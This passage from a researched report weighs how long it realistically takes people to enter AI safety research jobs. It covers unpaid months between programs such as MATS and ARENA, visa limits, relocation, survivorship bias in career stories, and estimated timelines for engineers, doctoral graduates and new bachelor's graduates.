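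The UK AI Security Institute accepted two of the author's proposals for a program that paid people to build evaluations, and they were paid for one after about three weeks of work. The author considered this more significant than their time at MATS or ARENA. It brought income and a useful public result, but not a stable job.

Other people spend a long time applying. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes a new role that followed 24 job applications in 2024, then another 27 applications and seven work tests in the first four months of 2025. The applicant considered many types of work, so this isn't a typical search for a research job. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

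People who succeed have more reason to tell their story, and career guides prefer encouraging examples. People who return to their old profession after a year of applications are much harder to find. The available career stories are therefore useful for seeing what can speed up or delay entry, but not for estimating the chances of success.

### Unpaid months, visas and moving

The engineer in the timeline can keep earning for the first nine and a half months because the study is part-time. The gap in income comes after MATS, when the stipend has ended and the job search may take three months or more. An extension postpones that gap and gives the engineer more time to look for work, which is one reason starting a job later can be financially safer than starting one earlier.

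The bachelor's graduate faces a harder wait, because studying full-time means going 14 months without a stipend. ARENA covers housing, food and travel for about one of those months but doesn't pay participants. At an assumed $2,000 a month, the graduate would need about $26,000 for the other 13 months or so. Working half-time and studying 20 hours a week would reduce that amount, but preparation would take 12 months instead of 6, and the salaried job would start in month 32 instead of month 26.

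*How to be an AI safety research engineer* suggests funding the transition with Coefficient Giving's career transition grants, mainly for mid-career people who already have valuable skills. It also suggests that students live on their student loans while they work through ARENA's material, which avoids a separate unpaid period, though they still have to repay the loans.

A program can make fellows more aware of the shortage of money. Rocket and colleagues found that fellows in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort saw fewer obstacles to an alignment career at the end than at the start, but saw funding as a bigger obstacle. More than 60% still considered their publication record an obstacle. These fellows could easily spend several more months on grant-funded research to produce a paper, even if they wanted a job immediately.

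*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (2025) argues that poor career advice does the most harm to professionals with high switching costs. A mid-career professional who gives up a senior job, moves a family and then returns to their old field may lose far more than a student who spends a summer on a course, so an expected wait that is reasonable for the student can be too risky for the professional.

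Part-time programs reduce this risk. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week course for people who can't pause their careers or studies, or leave their families for months. An engineer on such a course may take longer to build the same skills but keeps their salary.

Visas affect where and when people can work. During MATS's 2024 extension, fellows could get a visa to do independent research in London for up to six months. MATS described American rules as more restrictive, typically limiting visits to three months. Almost half of the fellows worked remotely, mainly for visa-related or personal reasons. That extension lasted four months, within the British limit, but current extensions last 6 to 12 months, so a fellow on the same visa might have to leave partway through.

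Fellows from outside the United States may also finish a program with good research but no right to work in the country. In the 2024 survey of extension fellows, 30–50% of respondents raised concerns about visas or location, including a lack of research groups and remote jobs in countries such as India. MATS doesn't report how many months these problems added to job searches.

Moving can also be difficult at short notice. ARENA gave successful applicants about six weeks between their offers and the start of its eighth round, and eight of the 35 people selected couldn't attend for personal reasons. Reapplying for the next course would delay them by about five months. Remote research is possible, but *How to be an AI safety research engineer* argues that newcomers learn much more in San Francisco or London. Its author works from Christchurch, New Zealand, and travels regularly to meet people.

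### Does one to two years still hold?

The one-to-two-year estimate holds only for people who eventually succeed. Suppose 100 people try to enter the field and 30 of them get research jobs after an average of 18 months. That average would be correct for those 30, but a newcomer who took it as a prediction would be ignoring the 70 who never got a job. Nobody knows the real numbers, because no study has followed people from the day they decided to enter.

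One to two years is a fair estimate for **experienced software engineers**. The route through MATS takes 15 to 21.5 months without a rejection, and one rejection can extend it to slightly more than two years. Applying directly for jobs can take less than a year. Tougher competition and employers' preference for independent researchers probably make a six-week move like Ziegler's much rarer now, but engineers may not need a program. 80,000 Hours quotes an Anthropic hiring manager who wanted to interview anyone able to add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, within a few weeks. An engineer who can already do that would lose little by applying for jobs first.

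Doctoral graduates in machine learning may need less than a year if their research is close to what a safety team does, though that figure excludes the four to six years they have already spent on research training. Graduates from more distant fields may need longer. Many participants in ARENA's eighth round were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers hoping to leave academia, with backgrounds that included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. For them, a short course followed by a fellowship could easily bring the total to one or two years.

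**New bachelor's graduates** have a good chance of receiving a first research stipend within two years if a program accepts them, but two years is optimistic for a salaried research job. Their timeline is 26 months with an extension, or 30 with one rejection, and experience requirements can lengthen it. Many of MATS's extension fellows worried that leading AI companies wanted three to five years of engineering experience. In the few advertisements in *AIS Hiring Snapshot* that stated a minimum, it was typically about the same. Some employers will accept excellent research instead, but graduates who need the experience can't get it within two years. Working as a software engineer first might be a better plan, since it provides an income and strengthens later applications.

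The first salaried job may not be stable either. The bachelor's graduate who received a first stipend in month 14 might start a one-year contract in month 26 and a permanent job in month 38. Any of the three could reasonably count as entering the field, but only the permanent job would give someone with a family or a mortgage the security they had before.
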